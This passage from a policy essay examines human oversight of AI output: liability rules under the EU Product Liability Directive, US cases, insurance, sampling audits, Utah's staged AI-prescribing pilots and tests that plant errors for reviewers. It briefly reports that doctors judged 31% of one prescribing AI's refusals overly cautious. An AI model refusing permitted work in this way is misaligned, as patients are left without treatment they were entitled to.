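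The second objection is more serious because it implies that an oversight rule can be worse than none. Suppose a court wants to use software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Critics object that the predictions are unreliable, and the court replies that a judge always makes the final decision. The argument ends there, although nobody has shown that judges can tell which predictions are wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of such risk scores in sentencing, partly because they came with written warnings and were not to determine the sentence. If something goes wrong, the official who followed the score may also take the blame instead of the people who bought or built the software.

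Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could review that justification before the agency went ahead.

His first objection has strong support for some tasks, such as medical diagnosis with an AI that usually outperforms the doctor, but later evidence doesn't support applying it as broadly as he does. The default judgment experiment suggests that human review can work when reviewers can quickly look up the evidence. A law could reasonably require human review in those cases and rely on other safeguards elsewhere.

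The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Green shows that governments cite human oversight when they defend algorithms, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithms without it. An agency with no oversight rule might have used the same software without human oversight. A test would have to compare similar agencies with and without such a rule, and count both the systems they adopted and the errors that reached the public.

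Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what that person can do, but they point out that these people serve many purposes besides correcting errors. A person can give reasons for a decision, treat the applicant with respect, slow down a process that moves too fast, or take responsibility for the result. Someone who has lost a welfare payment may reasonably want to speak to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This argument fits the GDPR's right to contest a decision well, but it doesn't justify Cigna's practice, because patients got neither a careful review nor anyone to talk to.

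In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. They would have to justify their decisions, share them with others and submit to outside scrutiny. This would probably make 1.2-second reviews harder to hide, but it would also require more people, and a shortage of people caused the problem in the first place.

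The AI Act came after Green's survey and partly answers his second objection. Human oversight is only one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 14 aims it particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met the others. A provider cannot excuse an inaccurate hiring tool by pointing to the manager who reads its rankings, because the Act separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy. But Article 14 does not require the provider to show, before the first sale, that such managers notice when a ranking is wrong.

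## Liability for defective AI output

Laws on human oversight mostly specify who must review AI output. Liability law makes somebody pay for the harm errors cause and lets them choose how to prevent it. A hospital that has to pay for missed tumours could give its radiologists more time, buy better software, add an AI checker or stop using AI for difficult scans. The regulator would not need to know which works best. But the hospital will take such steps only if it expects to pay for most of the harm, which is often not the case.

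### How much checking a share of the damage buys

Take the company from the earlier example, which produces 10,000 AI drafts a day. An escaped error costs 600 minutes of later work, but suppose the company bears only a fifth of that, or 120 minutes, and its customers bear the rest. With Lijo's formula, the error rate at which checking begins to pay is:

if the company bears all the harm: 5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

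if it bears a fifth: 5 ÷ (120 − 10) ≈ 4.5%

Above this threshold, the share of drafts that go out with an error equals the threshold, so it also rises from 0.85% to 4.5%. The table shows the effect if the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Checking time per draft | Reviewers needed | Errors escaping per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.3 minutes | 343 | 85 |
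| A fifth | 3.9 minutes | 110 | 455 |

By checking less, the company saves about 720 working hours a day, even after bearing its share of the additional harm. Its customers lose about 2,960 hours. The gap is much smaller when the AI rarely makes errors. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the company that bears a fifth of the harm checks nothing, and 100 errors go undetected each day instead of 85.

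Catalini and colleagues derive the same result for the whole economy. In their model, each deployer's checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. A deployer stops when further checking would cost more than the harm it would save that deployer, so a deployer who bears none of the harm does no checking. If the cost of each additional unit of checking is proportional to the amount already done, and every unit prevents the same amount of harm, a deployer who bears a fifth of the harm does a fifth of the checking that would be best for society.

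The remedy is to make the expected penalty equal to the damage:

probability of detection × penalty = damage

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an employee will choose the amount of checking that is best for society if the penalty for approving defective work equals the damage divided by the chance of detection. If an error does €1,000 of damage and one error in five is detected, the penalty must be €5,000. The proof assumes that the employee is indifferent to risk, cannot influence the chance of an audit and can afford the fine.

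Courts usually award compensation for the harm and nothing more, so if one victim in five sues successfully, a deployer pays for only a fifth of the harm on average. That is enough to make the careful company in the table behave like the careless one.

When AI output is very expensive to check, full liability leads firms to use less AI instead of checking more. The AI hiring plan from the earlier example saved a firm $80 and did $500 of damage on average, while checking it cost $20,000. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would go back to having a person write the plan.

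These calculations assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if a court decides that it checked too little. A negligence rule can lead to the same 12.3 minutes of checking, but the court has to work out how long the review should have taken and how long it did take.

### The EU's new rules for defective software

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

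The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a summary of the law. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products. But if an update or continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, the new directive treats it as a new product from that moment.

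A directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft, with no government bill yet in parliament. People in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

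A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An AI tool is therefore not defective merely because it made a mistake or because a better tool exists. If a diagnostic tool misses 1% of tumours, a court has to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a lower rate. This resembles deciding whether the provider was at fault for taking too little care. Hacker (2023) therefore argued in *The European AI Liability Directives* that the contrast between the proposed directive's "supposedly strict" liability and fault-based liability is fictional.

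Providers cannot avoid liability simply by telling users to check everything. The preamble says that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes use by a machine operator who loses concentration. A court could apply the same reasoning to automation bias and find a system defective if it is safe only when its reviewer always stays careful.

A patient will rarely know why an AI tool missed her tumour. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the provider refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If a defect is established and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes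 proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can rebut all of these presumptions.

Providers have a reason to keep good records, because test results and logs can help rebut a presumption, and a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective. The logging presumption is of limited use against AI for now, because most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

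A hospital that only uses an AI tool is not its manufacturer. Januschewsky reaches the same conclusion about businesses that only use AI internally, though they remain liable under existing rules. The directive therefore encourages providers to reduce errors without giving hospitals any new reason to catch them.

### Why a wrong report is usually outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The directive excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from one of these harms.

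| What the AI does | Does the directive apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software misses a tumour and the patient gets sicker | Yes, if the software is defective | Injury |
| A home assistant deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if the software is defective | Loss of private data |
| An investment agent loses a customer's savings | No | Pure economic loss |
| A hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
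| A report with invented figures leads a company into a bad investment | No | Pure economic loss, and a company cannot claim |
| A chatbot recommends a poisonous plant and the user eats it | Unclear | Injury counts, but information is not a product |

The last row is unclear because the preamble says that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of print in 2021, when it held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. A chatbot's advice is different because the software itself composed it, so a court could treat the mistake as a software fault, but the directive does not settle the question.

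Most professional work that AI now produces, such as briefs, reports and business plans, causes financial harm when it is wrong. Victims must sue in contract or negligence. A client can sue a consultant for breach of contract, but other people who relied on the consultant's report will find it harder to recover their losses. German negligence law generally does not protect purely financial interests, and English law usually requires that the report's author took on responsibility towards the person who relied on it.

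Contracts can also leave the loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses caused by its AI agent. A company cannot use a contract to escape liability under the directive, but this protection does not cover lost money.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have filled part of the gap, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. According to Hacker's comparison, the directive would have covered claims against professional users as well as manufacturers, possibly including those for financial loss and violations of fundamental rights. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, without creating strict liability.

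In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the case for a new attempt at an AI liability law, which Benifei's colleagues disagree about. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member who said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house. Product liability already covers exploding chargers, so the better argument for a new law is that it could cover customers who lose their savings.

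### Cases and bills in North America

The best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website.

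The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and because it rests on negligence, a more careful airline might have won. But it shows that negligence law can cover a purely financial loss that the EU directive would exclude.

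California has barred a version of the airline's first argument since January 2026. Defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot claim in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review that distinction in this case.

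In the same month as the Florida ruling, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was untrue and did not publish it, which protected both Walters and OpenAI. OpenAI won, partly because it had warned users about errors and because Walters could not show that he had suffered damage.

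Providers may also be able to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, say it is unclear whether the law covers AI output, because a model draws on other people's text but produces errors of its own.

The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover more kinds of harm than the EU directive. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

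The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. Both bills went to committee and neither has become law. They would have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

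### Should the provider, the deployer or the reviewer pay?

The RISE Act would leave more liability with the professional who uses the AI. Its supporters can argue that a doctor knows the patient and can reject bad advice. However, the experiments described earlier suggest that doctors often fail to notice when a usually accurate system is wrong. A provider can correct a fault for every hospital at once, and each hospital decides how the tool fits into its work and how much time reviewers get.

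De Chiara and colleagues analyse this choice in a theoretical model. A user receives a recommendation from an AI and can pay to check whether it rests on sound information. Suppose 80% of recommendations rest on sound information and are correct, and half of the rest are wrong, so 10% of all recommendations are wrong. If checking exposes half of the unsound ones, about 5.6% of those that pass are wrong. A user who must pay for the harm from a wrong recommendation has a good reason to check. If the provider must pay instead, the user's only reason to check is their reputation, but the provider has a reason to make the AI more accurate.

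In the model, the user should be liable only if liability gets them to check the AI's output. Once the AI is accurate enough to use unchecked, the provider should be liable. The model also implies that the provider may invest less in accuracy when people get better at checking. A compromise is to make the provider liable unless the user failed to check, but a court would then need evidence of whether the user checked.

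In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) argue that liability should be the main way of regulating AI. They doubt that human oversight can work, because reviewers who can only look at samples will miss rare failures and may react too late to those they notice. They would divide liability between developers and deployers according to how often a system is deployed and where the harm originates, for example in its data or its training.

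Individual reviewers are the worst candidates for liability. In the company that bears all the harm, a reviewer spends the ideal 12.3 minutes on each draft, handles about 29 drafts a day and still lets an error through roughly every four days. A reviewer who had to pay for these errors would owe the equivalent of about 148 minutes of work per six-hour day without having done anything wrong. Few people would take the job, and those who did could protect themselves by rejecting good drafts.

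Employers usually pay the damages when employees make mistakes at work, but the employees can still lose their jobs or licences, or go to prison. Madeleine Elish's 2019 article on moral crumple zones examines the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that in both cases attention focused on the operators' mistakes, even though automated systems had shaped what they could see and do. Her term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The two cases show how this happens, but they are too few to show how common it is.

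In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Unlike the people Elish mainly has in mind, she might have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had assigned her alone to a monotonous task that people do badly.

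Courts can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had reached for his dropped phone while using Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU directive, if a defective tool and a careless doctor together harm a patient, the tool's provider owes the patient full compensation, however the blame is divided between them.

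### Objections to relying on liability

Liability can discourage useful AI. Suppose radiologists miss 200 cancers in a large screening programme, and courts consider 20 of these misses negligent. An AI system misses only 120, but courts attribute 60 of them to a defect. The safer system leads to three times as many successful claims. A hospital might therefore stay with its radiologists, unless the system saves enough money to cover the claims. Lawmakers could reduce this distortion by defining defects in a way that compares an AI system's error rate with that of the people it replaces.

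Victims may also be unable to prove that the AI caused their harm. If the figures from the trial with Spanish family doctors described earlier are taken at face value, the AI caused only about 30% of the wrong diagnoses on which it and the doctors agreed. A patient who has to show that the AI more likely than not caused the error would lose every time. If the court instead presumed causation and the provider could not rebut it, the provider would pay for more than three times the harm its AI had caused. Paying each patient 30% of their loss would make total damages match the harm the AI caused, but courts award such partial damages only in limited circumstances.

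A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a start-up with €2 million sells an AI tool that could do €100 million of damage, it can lose at most 2% of the worst-case damage. It will take too little care for the same reason as the company that bears a fifth of the harm. Under the EU directive, victims can often claim compensation from an importer or another liable company, and governments may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. Such a scheme gives the start-up a reason to check more only if the start-up's contributions depend on its risk.

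### What insurers will and won't cover

Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory liability insurance. Insurance ensures that victims get paid, and insurers can give companies a reason to check AI output by charging careless ones more. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI companies to sell guaranteed results, with compensation if the AI fails. This would favour companies with enough capital to pay claims and enough records of past failures to predict future ones, so a few large firms might dominate the market.

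If an insurance premium does not depend on how carefully a company checks AI output, an insured company has less reason to check than an uninsured one. Insurers therefore have to inspect their customers' checking or learn from past claims, but there are few claims involving new AI systems.

Some insurers are instead excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns that businesses' existing policies may leave gaps under the new product liability law.

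Other insurers sell cover for AI that performs poorly. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it would not automatically cover a single wrong answer. The insurer therefore has a reason to test the chatbot before and during use, but the policy doesn't give anyone a reason to check each answer.

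Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing €100,000 through an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect between 70 and 130 claims in almost any year, at an average total cost of about €10 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs €1 billion in reserve. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* quoted an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

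Nuclear power is a precedent for insuring very large risks. The operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law limits the operators' liability to that amount, so the public bears the risk of any further damage. Mandatory cover for AI would need a similar limit, and developers would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it.

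The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 billion catastrophe. A court would add $10 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the catastrophe. The developer would have a reason to reduce the risk while it could still pay. But the court would have to estimate a probability that nobody has measured, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

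## Review requirements that could be tested and enforced

Where liability gives companies too little reason to check AI output, regulators can require checking in advance. A rule could go beyond requiring a reviewer and let an inspector measure how much output people check, how well they check it, or how many errors remain afterwards.

### Checking everything or checking a sample

Suppose a company's AI issues 10,000 prescriptions a week, and 1% of them are wrong. A doctor needs five minutes to check a prescription and notices 80% of the errors. The company's software flags a tenth of the prescriptions as doubtful, including 60% of the wrong ones.

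| What doctors check before issue | Doctors' hours per week | Errors stopped | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 833 | 80 | 20 |
| Only flagged prescriptions | 83 | 48 | 52 |
| A random sample of 300 | 25 | about 2 | about 98 |

Reviewing every output stops the most errors but costs the most. An inspector can easily confirm that a doctor approved each prescription, but not that the doctor read it. If the doctors spend one minute on each prescription instead of five, the company saves 667 hours a week and its records look the same. Reviewing every output best suits work like the default judgments, where reviewers can look up the evidence quickly.

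A sampling audit tells the company and the regulator how often the AI is wrong. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result is the same for 10,000 prescriptions as for 10 million, so auditing can keep up with almost any growth in output. A rule should therefore specify the number of cases to audit rather than a percentage. Suppose 1% of prescriptions contain an error. A company that audits 5% of 1,000 prescriptions checks 50 and has only a 39% chance of finding an error. At 100,000 prescriptions, the same rule would require 5,000 checks, far more than are needed to detect a 1% error rate.

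But a sample barely protects individual patients, since about 98 of the 100 wrong prescriptions still go out. It also tends to miss rare disasters. If one prescription in 10,000 could kill, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. And a company that picks its own sample can choose easy cases or tidy the files first, so the regulator should draw the sample.

### How Utah withdraws its doctors in stages

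Utah is testing a gradual move from full review to sampling. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, based on photographs and a medical history. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so sampling would begin after about 600 patients rather than 500.

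If the doctors find no errors, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of cases, by the clean-audit rule described earlier.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong prescriptions per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

For acne creams, 0.6% is probably low enough. The wrong cream will usually irritate the skin or fail to help, the patient can stop using it, and Nolla's weekly check-ins let her report the problem. A limit of 3% is less reassuring, but doctors still review the next 400 cases soon after the AI has prescribed. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, 500 clean cases would be far too few.

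Fadul also said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none had errors and the cases resembled real ones, the limit would fall to 0.03%. But he gave no error rate, and prepared cases may not include the blurry photographs and the allergies that patients forget to mention in real ones.

If the reviewing doctor notices only 80% of errors, 500 clean reviews would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.75%. That result applies only to acne. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its acne record would be little evidence of how it would perform there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that operators of software agents widen an agent's authority within one class of action at a time and carry no evidence over to another class. The same principle makes sense for drugs.

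In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they are issued and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Its list of benchmarks includes the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark.

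Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A later Utah pilot does have pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail the first stage. Legion could pass it with four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

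But a disagreement is not necessarily dangerous. Doctronic's doctors objected by asking for more information, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, says the company rated none of its reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". A pass mark should therefore weigh errors by severity, so that missing one fatal drug interaction counts for more than asking ten needless questions.

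The doctors also judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but a retuned system is partly new, so the cases doctors reviewed before the change are weaker evidence about it. A staged rule needs to specify which changes send a company back to an earlier stage.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement too late, and called for the pilot to be suspended. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but the design intends it, since doctors who approved every renewal indefinitely would save no time. A more serious weakness is that the state's summary of the Legion pilot gives no pass mark for the final stage of monthly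 sampling. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, but a company and its patients should know in advance how many errors in a sample would bring back closer review by doctors.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Reviewing only flagged cases is a compromise between cost and protection, and the balance depends on who decides what gets flagged. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. The setups were almost equally accurate, scoring between 68.2% and 70.3%. But when Yorke applied the same rule to all eight, referring every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person, the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

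Some of this spread comes from how Yorke extracted the scores, because in some setups they did not refer to the final answer. But a company could still obey a regulator's rule to "review all low-confidence outputs" while choosing the setup that sends almost nothing to its reviewers.

Flagging cases where several setups disagree would not solve this either. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same answer, but it differed from the human coders' answer. A disagreement flag would have missed all of these cases, which made up just over half of the main setup's errors. To catch such errors, a rule could also require a random audit of unflagged cases.

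Flags are more useful when they tell the reviewer where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports a November 2026 simulation in which an AI looks for errors made by caseworkers in SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. The study is therefore about directing scarce reviewers, not about the AI's own mistakes.

The simulation compares three ways of choosing what experienced staff double-check before a payment goes out. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by their risk of error, and staff must find any error themselves. In the second, an AI reads the file and flags a specific problem, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. In the combined method, staff check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest households, then search risky cases that the AI did not flag.

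Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags point to real errors. Staff need five minutes per flag and correct 80% of the real errors. Without a flag, they need ten minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there.

From October 2027, states in which wrong payments reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, the combined method brings 26 below that rate, the risk model 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the risk model and the combined method succeed, the risk model typically costs about seven times as much.

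Part of this advantage comes from the assumptions. An hour spent on flags corrects 7.7 errors on average, while an hour of searching without them would correct about three even if every part searched contained an error. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and the combined method stayed cheaper in most places. But the AI tool is hypothetical, and an agency would have to test a real one on real files. Such a tool also cannot detect income that a household never reported. AI flags alone bring between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which errors the tool can detect.

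The federal rule behind the simulation is a useful model. Auditors intensively re-examine a random sample of cases in each state, and the state pays if too many errors got through. The rule does not specify how many people must check a payment, and staff who approve files without reading them would not help a state to pass. Because of the rule, some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. Regulators of AI should expect a similar side effect, since a company that faced a limit on errors might turn away the customers whose cases are hardest.

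### Testing the reviewers

Caseload limits and minimum review times address rushed review. American laboratories have long had a caseload limit for people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. Each person may examine no more than 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which allows an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. When software selects the parts of a slide to examine, the slide counts as half a slide toward the limit. The laboratory must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that seemed normal, and its staff must pass a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses.

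A limit on its own can only guarantee that reviewers had time to look. A doctor who must spend five minutes on every prescription can open the file and do something else until the time is up. A fixed minimum also wastes time on easy cases that hard ones need, so a daily maximum number of cases is better than a minimum time for each. Evidence from patent offices suggests that time affects the quality of review. The time needed differs between tasks, and a regulator has to find it by measuring what reviewers catch.

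Planting known errors among real cases measures how many errors a reviewer catches. Airports already test security staff this way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. For our prescribing company, a regulator could require doctors to catch 90% of planted errors. A doctor who catches 29 out of 29 has shown this with 95% confidence, because someone with a lower catch rate would do so less than 5% of the time. If one prescription in 100 is planted and the doctor checks 72 a day, the test takes about eight weeks and adds about 1% to the work.

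Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one in 100 did. If an AI makes few errors, planted ones can give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

A company could cheat by planting errors that are easy to spot, so someone else should supply them and base them on mistakes the AI has really made. The test must also count false alarms, since a doctor who rejects everything would catch every planted error. And it should check whether each rejection takes effect. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that can stop the system. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a Florida case in which a lawyer told the court that he had found and corrected the invented citations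 in an AI-generated draft. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Hopkins therefore wants each approval to apply to one specific version.

Regulators could require operators to publish override rates, which measure how often reviewers change a system's answers. This would take little extra work because most systems already record those changes. A clinic whose doctors changed only three prescriptions in 100,000 would have to explain why. But a low rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking carefully, and if regulators set a target, reviewers can reach it by changing things that don't matter.

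A second review can make such numbers more informative, but Doctronic's figures show how it can also bias them upward. When a first doctor objected to a recommended renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved in 97% of all recommended renewals, which means that about two thirds of the objections did not convince the second doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare, however, the second doctor saw only the cases to which the first had objected, so the procedure could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair procedure would also send the second doctor a random sample of approved renewals, without revealing what the first had decided.

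The most demanding rule would require a company to prove before deployment that human review catches errors, as Green proposed for government agencies. The company would have reviewers check the AI's work on cases with known answers, then compare the final decisions with those of the AI alone. The default judgment study did much of this with 66 law students, so a trial need not be large. A small clinic could not afford its own trial, but the provider could run one for all clinics that use the system in the same way.

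Companies would be tempted to run the trial with rested reviewers and generous deadlines. A regulator could make the trial's conditions binding, so that a company whose reviewers had ten minutes per case in the trial could not give them four at work. The regulator would also have to define success. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but do not consistently cover errors that several setups share or how cases reach a reviewer. The EU's documents leave providers important choices about what counts as good enough.

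Some trials will show that reviewers make the results worse. A sensible law would then let the company drop case-by-case review and rely on audits and safety records, rather than require a safeguard that failed its test.

### Making checking cheaper for everyone

All of these rules require expert time, so governments could also try to increase its supply. Companies invest too little in doing so because others share the benefits.

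A public registry of AI failures would help reviewers learn where a system tends to go wrong and supply realistic errors for tests. Pilots have reported mistakes to a similar registry, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since the 1970s, confidentially and with some protection from penalties. Companies may fear lawsuits or bad publicity and report little, so an AI registry would need similar protection or a legal duty to report. It should also record how often people use each system and how ordinary cases turn out. Without those figures, nobody could calculate an error rate from it, which is also a limit of Charlotin's database of invented citations.

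Old cases with known outcomes could also train beginners. A trainee who reviews an AI's loan decisions from five years ago can learn within minutes which borrowers repaid. In the earlier example from Catalini and colleagues, AI halved the time people spend on work that trains them. If an hour of simulation taught as much as an hour of work, people would have to spend a quarter of their working time on simulations to keep their experience at the old level. Few employers would pay for that when the trainee can leave for a competitor. This is the best argument for public funding. However, training on old cases may prepare people to find the errors that were common then rather than current ones.

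Provenance records, which are cheaper, show which model produced a document, which sources it used, and who changed or approved it. A reviewer can then go straight to the sources instead of searching for them. But a record can be false. Hopkins describes a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had not transcribed or certified them. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted her. A digital signature would have made the forgery harder, but it proves only who signed a document, not that its content is correct.

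### Who should employ the checkers

Most of these measures are easier to trust if someone other than the company checks compliance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose "regulatory markets," in which the government sets the acceptable level of risk and licenses private verifiers, and AI companies must hire one. Verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better tests, and the government would not have to employ experts in everything.

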